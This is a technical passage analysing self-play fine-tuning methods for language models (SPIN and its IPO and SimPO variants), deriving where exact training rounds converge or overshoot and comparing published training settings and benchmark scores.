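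Preference data comes from a judge who has read both responses, whereas SPIN always prefers the data-set response because of its source, even if the model's answer is just as good. One of Chen and colleagues' examples asks whether two addresses in Bonn are the same place. The data-set answer is no. The starting model and the model after round 0 answer yes, but the model after round 1 correctly answers no. If the next round samples that answer, the loss treats it as the rejected response, although its only remaining faults are in wording and detail.

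The rejected responses also change from round to round. In the earlier example about commuting in Southampton, the model's answer no longer contained the invented percentages after one round. It now began with a disclaimer that the model lacked the latest figures, as the answer in the data did, so the two were much harder to tell apart. Chen and colleagues compare this progression to curriculum learning, in which training moves from easy examples to difficult ones.

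DPO usually keeps one reference model throughout, so its implicit reward measures the total change since training began. SPIN replaces the reference after every round, which resets every implicit reward to zero. Suppose a response loses 10 units of log-likelihood in each of four rounds. It ends up 40 units below its starting value, but each round's loss measures only that round's drop of 10. SPIN's KL term therefore limits movement within each round, but not total drift from the original model.

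### Where one exact round ends

Chen and colleagues prove a formula for the model that minimises the SPIN loss exactly. We can derive it by looking at one prompt and two different responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$. These can meet in either of two ways. The data may supply $y_1$ and the model $y_2$, or the other way round, with probabilities

$$a = p_{\text{data}}(y_1)\,\pi_t(y_2), \qquad b = p_{\text{data}}(y_2)\,\pi_t(y_1)$$

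Let $g$ be the implicit reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$. The first case contributes $\ell(g)$ to the loss and the second contributes $\ell(-g)$, so the pair's total contribution is $a\,\ell(g) + b\,\ell(-g)$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$-a\,\sigma(-g) + b\,\sigma(g) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e^{g} = \frac{\sigma(g)}{\sigma(-g)} = \frac{a}{b}$$

The contribution is convex in $g$, so this is its minimum. Taking logarithms and writing out $a$ and $b$,

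$$g = \log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)}$$

The right-hand side is the difference between the two responses' values of a single score, $\log(p_{\text{data}}(y)/\pi_t(y))$, so this score gives the best gap for every pair. A single score can always describe authorship labels in this way, but it can't always describe human preferences, as the earlier example with responses A, B and C showed.

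For all the gaps to take their best values, the implicit reward of each response must equal this score, up to a constant $c$ that depends only on the prompt:

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} + c$$

Dividing by $\lambda$ and taking exponentials gives the result:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

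At $\lambda = 1$ the old model cancels and $\pi_{t+1} = p_{\text{data}}$, so a single exact round would reach the data distribution from any starting model that gives every response in the data nonzero probability.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The data contain A 80% of the time, and the current model writes it 50% of the time. In 100 pairs, we expect 40 with A from the data and B from the model, 10 with the reverse and 50 with two identical responses. The identical pairs always have a gap of zero, so they don't affect training. In the others, A comes from the data four times as often as B, so the loss is lowest when the gap between A and B is $\log 4$. That minimum is 0.597, only slightly below the 0.693 at the start of training. Chen and colleagues show that this difference is a Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how well one can tell which response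 in a pair came from the data.

For other values of $\lambda$, it helps to follow the log-odds of A over B. Let $e_t$ be the model's log-odds minus those of the data. The formula then becomes

$$e_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right) e_t$$

The table shows the probability of A after each of three exact rounds.

| λ | $1 - 1/\lambda$ | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
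| 5 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | −9 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |

Chen and colleagues take the formula as confirmation that training naturally converges to the data distribution. For exact rounds with a fixed $\lambda$, that is true only if $\lambda$ is above 1/2. Below this value each round overshoots by more than the last, and they used $\lambda = 0.1$ for most of their training. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that the divergence from the data shrinks geometrically, but only for $\lambda \geq 1$. The reason is visible from

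$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) = \left(1-\frac{1}{\lambda}\right) D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_t) + \log \sum_y \pi_t(y)^{1-1/\lambda}\, p_{\text{data}}(y)^{1/\lambda}$$

For $\lambda \geq 1$, the sum on the right is at most 1, so its logarithm is never positive.

Real rounds are far from exact, which is probably why $\lambda = 0.1$ doesn't produce such large swings in practice. The derivation also averages over every pair the two distributions could produce, but a real data set has one good response per prompt, so a given pair of long responses will normally appear once, in one order. This is the unanimous case again, in which no finite gap minimises the logistic loss, so the learning rate and number of training steps determine where the model stops.

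### The same pairs with IPO and SimPO

Wang and colleagues adapted IPO and SimPO to self-play as baselines for their own method. In both, $y$ comes from the data and $y'$ from $\pi_t$, as in SPIN. Self-play IPO, or S-IPO, also uses $\pi_t$ as the reference model:

$$L_{\text{S-IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

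Self-play SimPO, or S-SimPO, has no reference model:

$$L_{\text{S-SimPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y'|}\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

| | SPIN | S-IPO | S-SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Previous round's model | Previous round's model | None |
| Function of the gap | Logistic | Squared | Logistic |
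| Target margin | None | $1/(2\tau)$ | $\gamma$ |
| Treatment of length | Sum over tokens | Sum over tokens | Average per token |
| Loss on a pair at the start of a round | $\log 2$ | $1/(4\tau^2)$ | Depends on how the model ranks the pair |

In ordinary IPO, $1/(2\tau)$ is the separation to reach by the end of training. S-IPO measures the gap from the latest model in each round, so the target becomes that much additional separation per round. With $\tau = 0.1$, a pair that appeared in each of four rounds would have a total target of 20 instead of 5.

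S-SimPO uses the previous model only to write the rejected responses. This avoids the mismatch between reward and likelihood described earlier, which *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) also reports for SPIN. However, nothing in the loss keeps the model close to where it started the round.

The formula for an exact SPIN round applies to neither variant because its derivation needs both the logistic curve and a reward measured against $\pi_t$. Chen and colleagues' more general convergence theorem doesn't cover S-IPO either, because S-IPO's loss rises once the gap passes a target.

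### SPIN's training settings

Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on the UltraChat conversations. They drew 50,000 prompts at random from a 200,000-conversation subset of UltraChat and used only the first exchange of each conversation. They trained for two passes over each round's pairs in batches of 64, using the RMSProp optimiser with no weight decay. Other settings changed between rounds. In the table, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi_1$ is the model after round 0, and so on. $\lambda$ appears as $\beta$ in the appendix of the SPIN paper.

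| Round | Authors of the rejected responses | Pairs | λ | Peak learning rate | Training time on eight A100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\pi_0$ | 50,000 | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.32 hours |
| 1 | $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ | 100,000 | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.64 hours |
| 2 | $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ | 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.64 hours |
| 3 | $\pi_2$ and $\pi_3$ | 100,000 | 5.0 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.64 hours |

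From round 1 onwards, half the rejected responses came from the round before. The written algorithm doesn't include this mixing, and it changes where an exact round ends. Let $m$ be the equal mixture of $\pi_{t-1}$ and $\pi_t$, and suppose that $\pi_t$ remains the reference for every pair. Repeating the derivation with $m$ as the source of rejected responses gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{m(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

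With older samples in the mixture, $\lambda = 1$ no longer leads to the data distribution. In the two-response example, suppose the model has just gone from 50% to the correct 80% for response A. The older samples lower A's share of the mixture to 65%, so the next exact round at $\lambda = 1$ would correct an error that the latest model no longer makes, raising its probability of A to about 90%.

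The increase in $\lambda$ for the last round follows Chen and colleagues' advice to take smaller steps as the model nears the data. An exact round at $\lambda = 5$ would remove a fifth of the remaining error in the log-odds. In practice, the increase mainly makes pairs lose their influence on the gradient sooner. A pair has almost no weight once its gap reaches 5, which requires the log-likelihoods of the two responses to move 50 units apart at $\lambda = 0.1$ but only one unit at $\lambda = 5$. The learning rate had also dropped to a fifth of its original value by then, so the model would probably have changed little in round 3 even if it was still far from the data distribution.

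Other groups have changed the training setup. In *NeMo-Aligner*, which describes an NVIDIA training toolkit, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from the Mistral-7B base model instead of a fine-tuned one. They left out the older samples, used the AdamW optimiser and trained for a single round of one pass over the data, yet reported a higher score on the chat test MT-Bench than Chen and colleagues' model. Wang and colleagues tested their method, SPACE, on both the Mistral base model and the fine-tuned Zephyr model. In each round they trained on 50,000 newly generated responses and carried none over from the round before.

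## What each loss asks for once the model matches the data

Suppose self-play succeeds, and after some rounds the model writes each response with the same probability as the source of the data. Wang and colleagues argue that SPIN, S-IPO and S-SimPO all break down at this point. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Over the rounds, the model's distribution approaches that of the data.
2. The response $y'$ that the model writes then coincides with the data-set response $y$.
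3. The gap between identical responses is zero for every setting of the parameters, so the loss is a constant.
4. Every model is therefore optimal, and training becomes unstable.

If $y$ and $y'$ are the same string, the loss on the pair is indeed the same for every model: $\log 2$ for SPIN, $1/(4\tau^2)$ for S-IPO and $\log(1+e^{\gamma})$ for S-SimPO. The weak point of the argument is its assumption that matching distributions produce matching responses. *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, by several of the same researchers, makes the same argument about SPIN, also starting from identical responses.

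### Equal distributions, different samples

Even if the model matches the data, $y$ and $y'$ can differ because they are sampled independently. The chance that they coincide is $\sum_y p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)^2$. For a prompt with two possible responses, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so 32% of pairs contain different responses.

The chance that two long samples are identical is negligible. If two samples that have matched so far also match on the next token 90% of the time, they match on all of their first 200 tokens with probability $0.9^{200}$, or about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. With one pair per prompt and 50,000 prompts, we would expect about 0.00004 identical pairs.

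A model can learn to reproduce a short factual answer exactly. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the prompt contains a news story about the singer Liam Payne and a question about which song he dedicated to his grandfather. After round 2 of their own method, the model's answer matched the data-set answer word for word. In their other example, a summary of a poet's career, the model's text still differed from the data-set text after round 2.

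An identical pair has a gradient of exactly zero, so it doesn't move the model at all. The other pairs determine where the loss is lowest. When $\pi_t = p_{\text{data}}$, the two responses in a pair are independent draws from one distribution, so each pair is as likely to occur in one order as in the other. Swapping the order reverses the sign of the gap $g$. Averaging over both orders gives

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\ell(g) + \ell(-g)\big)\right] \ge \ell(0)$$

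The inequality holds by Jensen's inequality, since the average of a convex function's values at $g$ and $-g$ is at least its value at their midpoint, zero. The logistic loss is strictly convex, so equality requires $g = 0$ for every pair that can occur. A language model gives every string some probability, so every pair of responses can occur. The ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_t$ must then be the same for every response, and because both sets of probabilities sum to 1, the ratio is 1. The current model is therefore the only distribution that minimises the loss.

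The table shows the calculation for the two-response prompt. Response A makes up 80% of both the data and the old model's outputs. Each column gives a candidate new model's average loss over all pairs.

| Loss | New model gives A 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $\ell(g) = 1 - g$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge, λ = 1 | 1.06 | 1 | 1 | 1.09 |
| SPIN (logistic), λ = 1 | 0.765 | 0.705 | 0.693 | 0.782 |
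| S-IPO, τ = 0.5 | 1.61 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.78 |
| S-SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.53 | 2.00 |

The SPIN and S-IPO losses are lowest at 0.80, where the model already is, while the S-SimPO loss is lowest at 0.50. Only the linear loss is flat, which is the behaviour Wang and colleagues describe.

Chen and colleagues use the same inequality in their Theorem 5.2. One half of the theorem states that a model matching the data is a global minimum of the SPIN loss for any $\lambda$. They don't prove that it is the only minimum, and under their assumptions it need not be. They require a convex $\ell$ that never increases and has a negative slope at zero. The linear loss meets these conditions, so the theorem allows the SPIN loss to be flat at the match. A strictly convex $\ell$, such as the logistic loss, rules this out.

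The other half of Theorem 5.2 concerns a model that differs from the data. For some $\lambda$, it states, such a model is not a global minimum. The proof compares it with the data distribution itself. At $\lambda = 0$ both have a loss of $\ell(0)$. As $\lambda$ increases from zero, the loss of the data distribution initially changes at the rate

$$\ell'(0)\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\|\pi_t) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_t\|p_{\text{data}})\big] < 0$$

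so for small enough $\lambda$ the data distribution has the lower loss. With the logistic loss, any positive $\lambda$ will do, because the formula for an exact round leaves the model unchanged only when it equals the data distribution.

Two details in the paper by Wang and colleagues may explain the error in the argument. First, they misprint the SPIN loss as $\ell$ of one log-ratio minus $\ell$ of the other. If the distributions are equal, the two terms have the same average for every model, so the misprinted loss would be constant. Second, they infer $y = y'$ from equal distributions when proving that their own method stays at the data distribution after reaching it. The substitution is harmless in that proof because their loss puts each response in a separate term, so only the two distributions matter. SPIN puts both responses inside one logistic function, where the substitution changes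 the result.

A gap can be zero at the current parameters without being zero for every model. In SPIN and S-IPO, every gap is zero at the start of every round, including round 0, because the model is then identical to its reference. Training still proceeds without difficulty from there if the data and the model differ.

### Losses that do become flat

With a linear loss, the average loss depends only on the mean score of each kind of response. Once the model matches the data, these means are equal whatever the new model is. If the model does not match the data, the linear loss has no lower bound, which is why Chen and colleagues rejected it.

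*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* studies the linear loss with scores restricted to the range from $-R$ to $R$. The best score is then $R$ for every response that is more likely under the data than under the model, and $-R$ for every response that is less likely. These scores don't depend on the size of the difference in probability, so the steps don't shrink as the model approaches the data.

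In the two-response example, each round moves the log-odds of A by $2R/\lambda$. If $R/\lambda = 0.5$ and A starts with probability 0.5, its log-odds start at 0 and move by 1 each round. The data's log-odds are $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, so the model's log-odds go from 0 to 1, then alternate between 2 and 1 forever. The model's probability of A therefore alternates between 0.88 and 0.73.

The main convergence theorem in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* covers this bounded linear case, with an added penalty for changing the scores between rounds. The theorem applies to the average of the models from all rounds, but practitioners keep the last model. In the example, the two alternating values average 0.81, which is very close to the data, although neither model is that close by itself.

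At a match, the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-g)$, has the same minimal value for any model whose gaps all lie between −1 and 1. The width of this range in log-likelihood depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a gap of 1 corresponds to 10 units of log-likelihood, so the model could make one response 22,000 times more likely relative to another without changing the loss. The instability argument therefore has some force against SPIN with a hinge loss, which Chen and colleagues allow but did not use in their main experiments.

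### Small signal, constant noise

A better case for instability starts from the gradient. At the beginning of a SPIN round with the logistic loss, the average gradient is

$$-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big]\Big)$$

As the distributions approach each other, the two averages increasingly cancel. A single pair still has a nonzero gradient unless its two responses have the same gradient, as identical strings do. The training signal therefore shrinks near a match, while the sampling noise stays about the same.

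Suppose the data choose A 80% of the time and the model has reached 78%. In 100 pairs for this prompt, we expect 17.6 with A from the data and B from the model, and 15.6 with the reverse. The difference between these counts has an expected value of 2 and a standard deviation of 5.8. The expected difference would reach twice the standard deviation at about 3,300 pairs. When the model was at 50%, the expected counts were 40 and 10, so 100 pairs were enough to show the difference clearly.

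Exactly minimising the loss magnifies the noise when $\lambda$ is small. When the model matches the data, 100 pairs contain on average 16 of each mixed kind. Among 32 mixed pairs, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 happens about one time in five. If the 20 favour A, the loss is lowest when the log-odds of A have risen by $\log(20/12)/\lambda$. This raises the probability of A from 80% to 87% at $\lambda = 1$, and to 99.8% at $\lambda = 0.1$.

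Suppose one exact SPIN round starts from a model that already matches the data. For large samples, the error in the log-odds after that round has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}/\lambda$ times that of ordinary maximum likelihood on the same number of data responses. This factor is 14 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.28 at $\lambda = 5$, which gives some support to Chen and colleagues' advice to raise $\lambda$ as the model nears the data.

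Each pair of long responses normally appears in only one order, so the loss on the actual training pairs has a nonzero gradient even when the model matches the data perfectly. That gradient depends on which responses the data source and the model happened to produce. SPIN's algorithm, as written, generates new model responses every round but reuses the same data-set responses, so the sampling noise in the data set doesn't average out over the rounds.

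The optimiser can make this worse. Chen et al. and Wang et al. both used RMSProp, which divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size. When the gradients shrink, the updates don't shrink in proportion, so a model with little left to learn can keep moving in directions set mostly by noise. Lowering the learning rate limits this movement.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* describes a similar danger that can arise even when the model doesn't completely match the data. For some prompts, the dataset answer may be no better than the model's, or worse in some respects. The label then carries little useful information, and the implicit reward can overfit to it.

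The uniqueness proof fixes the responses' absolute likelihoods because it averages over every possible pair and the probabilities sum to 1. With only two responses per prompt, SPIN and S-IPO, like DPO, don't fix these likelihoods, so both responses can lose probability. Wang and colleagues propose scoring each response separately, which addresses this weakness, although their vanishing-gap argument doesn't establish that the weakness exists.

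However, this freedom exists from the start of training. Wang and colleagues observed that in round 0, SPIN widened the gap while lowering the rewards of both the dataset responses and the model's own responses. A drop that early is poor evidence of a problem that arises only once the model matches the data.

### SPIN overshoots if λ is too small

Even without sampling noise, exact rounds can be unstable. A model is a fixed point if another round of exact training would leave it unchanged, but nearby models don't necessarily move towards it. The data distribution is a fixed point of SPIN for every positive $\lambda$, but SPIN returns to it after a small error only if $\lambda > 1/2$. As the previous section showed, each exact round multiplies $e_t$, the model's log-odds minus the data's, by $1 - 1/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.4$ the factor is −1.5, so an error of 0.01 grows to 0.58 after ten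 rounds. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the factor is −9, and the same error reaches a magnitude of 7.3 after three rounds.

In the two-response example, starting from 50% with $\lambda = 0.4$, the model gives A probabilities of 0.970, 0.150 and 0.998 in the first three rounds. The loss in each round has a unique minimum, and the model reaches it exactly. The process is unstable because each minimum lies on the opposite side of the data distribution from the previous model, and further from the data each time.

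The contraction lemma behind the geometric convergence result in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* assumes $\lambda \ge 1$, which excludes this case. At $\lambda = 2$, for example, the lemma guarantees that the KL divergence from the data at least halves in each round. The proof needs $\lambda \ge 1$ because it applies Jensen's inequality to $t^{1/\lambda}$, which is concave only in that range.

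With finitely many responses, the log-odds also converge for $\lambda$ between 1/2 and 1, alternating above and below those of the data. The KL divergence can still rise in some rounds. If the model starts at 99% for A and $\lambda = 0.55$, one exact round takes it to 22%. The absolute error in the log-odds falls from 3.2 to 2.6, but the KL divergence rises from 0.43 to 0.75.

The lemma doesn't cover SPIN at its usual setting of $\lambda = 0.1$. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* used the official code with the recommended settings in its comparison with SPIN.

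### S-IPO takes bounded steps

S-IPO has a positive target gap of $1/(2\tau)$ on every pair, even when the model already matches the data. It might therefore seem bound to push the model past the match. The two orders prevent this. At a match, pairs with a gap of $g$ are as common as pairs with a gap of $-g$, and the average loss for the two is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(g - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 + \left(-g - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right] = g^2 + \frac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

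This is lowest at $g = 0$. Theorem 5.2 as stated does not cover S-IPO, because the S-IPO loss rises beyond the target. The proof still works, because it requires only that the loss be convex and have a negative slope at zero, and the squared loss meets both conditions.

Wang and colleagues don't derive the result of an exact S-IPO round. To calculate it, let $u(y) = \log(\pi_{t+1}(y)/\pi_t(y))$ for one prompt, and write $\bar u_{\text{data}}$ and $\bar u_t$ for the averages of $u$ over data responses and over responses from $\pi_t$. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $u(y)$ to zero gives

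$$p_{\text{data}}(y)\left[u(y) - \bar u_t - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right] = \pi_t(y)\left[\bar u_{\text{data}} - u(y) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]$$

Solving for $u(y)$ shows that it equals a constant plus a multiple of

$$D(y) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_{\text{data}}(y) + \pi_t(y)}$$

which is the probability that $y$ came from the data if both sources are equally likely. The multiple is $k = 1/\tau - (\bar u_{\text{data}} - \bar u_t)$. Let $\delta$ be the average of $D$ over data responses minus its average over model responses. Then $\bar u_{\text{data}} - \bar u_t = k\delta$, so $k = 1/(\tau(1+\delta))$ and

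$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{D(y)}{\tau(1+\delta)}\right)$$

When the model matches the data, $D$ is 1/2 for every response and $\delta$ is zero. The exponential then multiplies every probability by the same factor, which normalisation removes, so the data distribution is a fixed point. It is the only fixed point among models that give every response nonzero probability, because $D$ is constant only if the two distributions are equal.

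Because both $D$ and $\delta$ lie between 0 and 1, a single round can change the log-odds between two responses by at most $1/\tau$, however far the model is from the data. SPIN has no such limit, because its step is proportional to the error. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* derives a bounded reward of the same form, proportional to $(p_{\text{data}} - \pi_t)/(p_{\text{data}} + \pi_t) = 2D - 1$, from a different objective.

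With only two possible responses, the S-IPO update simplifies to

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - \frac{1}{2\tau}\tanh\frac{e_t}{2}$$

For small errors, $\tanh(e_t/2)$ is about $e_t/2$, so each round multiplies the error by $1 - 1/(4\tau)$. This local factor is the same for any number of responses. Near the data, S-IPO therefore behaves like SPIN with $\lambda = 4\tau$. It returns to the data distribution after a small error only if $\tau > 1/8$.

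The table compares settings with matching local factors, starting from 50%. The data give A a probability of 0.8.

| Loss | Local factor | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, λ = 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.771 |
| S-IPO, τ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.646 | 0.726 | 0.764 |
| SPIN, λ = 0.4 | −1.5 | 0.970 | 0.150 | 0.998 |
| S-IPO, τ = 0.1 | −1.5 | 0.953 | 0.416 | 0.959 |

At the unstable settings, SPIN's swings grow without limit, while S-IPO settles into a cycle between about 0.96 and 0.40. S-IPO's bounded steps also make it slow when the model is far from the data. If the log-odds are off by 20 units, SPIN at $\lambda = 2$ corrects 10 units in the first exact round, but S-IPO at $\tau = 0.5$ corrects only one.

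### S-SimPO moves away from the data

S-SimPO's gap compares average log-likelihoods under the new model, without subtracting those of the old one. The argument from the two orders still applies. At a match, the average loss of a pair in both orders is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ell(g - \gamma) + \ell(-g - \gamma)\big]$$

which is again lowest at $g = 0$. For SPIN and S-IPO, a zero gap means no change from the old model. For S-SimPO it means that the two responses have the same log-likelihood per token under the new model. An exact round from a perfect match would therefore make all responses equally likely per token, whatever $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are. Wang and colleagues state that S-SimPO has the same problem as S-IPO, but this is a different one, and a more serious one, because the data distribution is generally not a fixed point at all.

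Over all possible strings, only the model that picks each token uniformly at random gives every response the same average log-likelihood. This model served earlier as SimPO's imaginary reference, and it appears here because of the connection with entropy. When the data and the model's text are indistinguishable, there is no reward to gain, so the best model depends only on the regulariser. A KL penalty keeps the model at its reference, while an entropy bonus favours the most random model available.

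The average gradient already pushes the model away from the data. Take two responses that are equally common in the data, with average log-likelihoods of −0.5 and −1.5, and set $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. When the more predictable response is preferred, the gap is 2 and the pair's weight is $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$. When the less predictable response is preferred, the gap is −2 and the weight is $\sigma(3) = 0.95$. Both orders are equally frequent, so on average training raises the likelihood of the less predictable response and lowers that of the other.

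In the two-response example, an exact S-SimPO round takes a model that starts at the correct 80% to 50%. The responses have one token each, so length normalisation plays no part. With $\gamma = 0$, repeating the SPIN derivation for this loss gives

$$\text{new log-odds} = \frac{\text{data log-odds} - \text{old log-odds}}{\beta}$$

At $\beta = 2$, the next two rounds take A from 50% to 67% and then to 59%. The sequence converges to 61%, where the log-odds are $(\log 4)/(1+\beta)$. A margin of $\gamma = 1$ moves the fixed point to about 65%, still well short of 80%. In these exact rounds, S-SimPO can converge, but to a flatter distribution than the data's.

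### How far a real round goes

Actual training stops far short of these minima. Chen and colleagues' settings for round 0 give only about 1,560 updates, with a very small learning rate.

A simple model shows how much difference stopping early makes. Suppose each SPIN round moves the log-odds only a fraction $s$ of the way from their old value to the exact minimum. The error then becomes

$$e_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{s}{\lambda}\right)e_t$$

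At $\lambda = 0.1$, covering a tenth of the distance would reach the data distribution exactly, and covering any fraction below a fifth would reduce the error. A setting that diverges under exact training can therefore work well with a small learning rate and few updates. The same applies to S-IPO near the data, with $4\tau$ in place of $\lambda$. For S-SimPO, stopping early slows the drift away from a match but doesn't reverse it, because the average gradient at a match points away from the data.

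The models in these experiments probably didn't come close to matching the data either. If they had, the data-set responses and the model's own would have about the same average log-likelihood under any model not fitted to those samples. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports that during round 1 of SPIN, the data-set responses had lower log-likelihoods than the model's own. Overfitting to the training pairs can't easily explain this, because SPIN's loss favours the data-set response in every pair, so overfitting would tend to make the data-set responses more likely than the model's own.

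## Measured scores over repeated rounds

Chen and colleagues saw steady gains from SPIN over four rounds. Wang and colleagues ran SPIN, S-IPO and S-SimPO for five rounds each and concluded that all three peak and then get worse. This disagreement needs explaining because the two groups used the same kind of data and had one starting model in common.

### The original SPIN experiment

The main measure in the original experiment was the average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, six benchmarks chosen by Hugging Face. They cover science questions (ARC), common sense (HellaSwag and Winogrande), general knowledge (MMLU), resistance to popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). Chen and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a chat test scored out of 10, up to round 2. All other scores are percentages.

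| Zephyr-7B with SPIN | Average of six | Gain | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | | 26.76 | 43.73 | 5.94 |
| Round 0 | 60.80 | 2.66 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 6.46 |
| Round 1 | 62.12 | 1.32 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 6.65 |
| Round 2 | 62.97 | 0.85 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 6.78 |
| Round 3 | 63.16 | 0.19 | 38.97 | 54.90 | |

GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for 78% of the total gain, while MMLU and Winogrande ended slightly below their starting scores. Training the same starting model with DPO on about 62,000 pairs rated by GPT-4 gave an average of 61.31, which SPIN passed in round 1 without any ratings. DPO training on the rated pairs still helped after round 3 of SPIN, raising the average from 63.16 to 64.05.

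Chen and colleagues read the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was nearing a limit. That may be right, but the lower learning rate in rounds 2 and 3 and the higher $\lambda$ in round 3 would probably have reduced the gains anyway, so this experiment can't separate convergence from the effect of these settings.

Training for more epochs (passes over the data) on the round-0 pairs, instead of starting a new round, never raised the scores to those of round 1. Most of the improvement came in the first two epochs, and then the scores levelled off.

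A new round therefore has an effect that longer training doesn't, but it changes several things at once. The model gets new rejected responses, and in round 1 it also got twice as many pairs. The new round also updates the reference model to match the current model, which resets every gap to zero. This reset alone could matter a good deal, because pairs that the model had already separated regain their weight in the gradient. The test doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from better rejected responses, the explanation that self-play suggests.

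Chen and colleagues list a single random seed, 42, for the round-0 model they released. The released models also give a rough idea of how much individual scores can vary. Their Hugging Face account, UCLA-AGI, lists the round-1 model at 30.86 on GSM8K and 76.64 on Winogrande, while the paper reports 35.78 and 72.30. The weights may not be exactly the same, and the evaluation may have differed. The round-1 averages are much closer, at 62.86 on Hugging Face and 62.12 in the paper. From round 1 to round 2, the average rises by 0.68 on Hugging Face, to 63.54, and by 0.85 in the paper. A difference of a few points on one benchmark between two papers is therefore weak evidence, but the trend of an average within one evaluation seems more reliable.

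### A chatbot wrote the human data

According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's Turbo models generated UltraChat's roughly 1.4 million dialogues, so a stronger chatbot wrote the "human" side of each pair. The same is true of the experiments by Wang and colleagues, who also drew 50,000 examples from UltraChat.

Chen and colleagues present SPIN as a way to improve a model without an expert annotator, whether a person or a more advanced language model. The self-play loop does run without one, but it trains the model to imitate responses written by a more advanced model. At least part of the gain could therefore be ordinary distillation, the transfer of a strong model's behaviour to a weaker one. The model can also learn to distinguish those responses from its own by the stronger model's habits, such as opening with a disclaimer about lacking current data, without learning what makes an answer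 good.

### Five rounds on Mistral-7B

Wang and colleagues started from the Mistral-7B base model and added four benchmarks to the leaderboard's six: IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count; BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks; GPQA, a graduate-level science test; and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The base model averaged 48.42 over all ten benchmarks and scored 37.68 on GSM8K.

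| Mistral-7B | Measure | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-IPO | Average | 48.54 | 48.13 | 48.24 | 48.45 | 48.42 |
| | GSM8K | 40.96 | 38.91 | 39.35 | 41.05 | 40.11 |
| S-SimPO | Average | 49.11 | 49.33 | 48.83 | 48.52 | 49.36 |
| | GSM8K | 39.67 | 41.51 | 37.09 | 35.22 | 34.38 |
| SPIN | Average | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| | GSM8K | 38.29 | 32.85 | 40.26 | 34.87 | 34.70 |

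Wang and colleagues say that every method notably improved on the base model and that the three gap-based methods then declined from their peak. S-IPO did neither. Its average stayed within a range of 0.41 points and ended equal to the base model's, while its GSM8K score was above the base model's in every round. S-IPO was therefore stable, though it arguably learned little.

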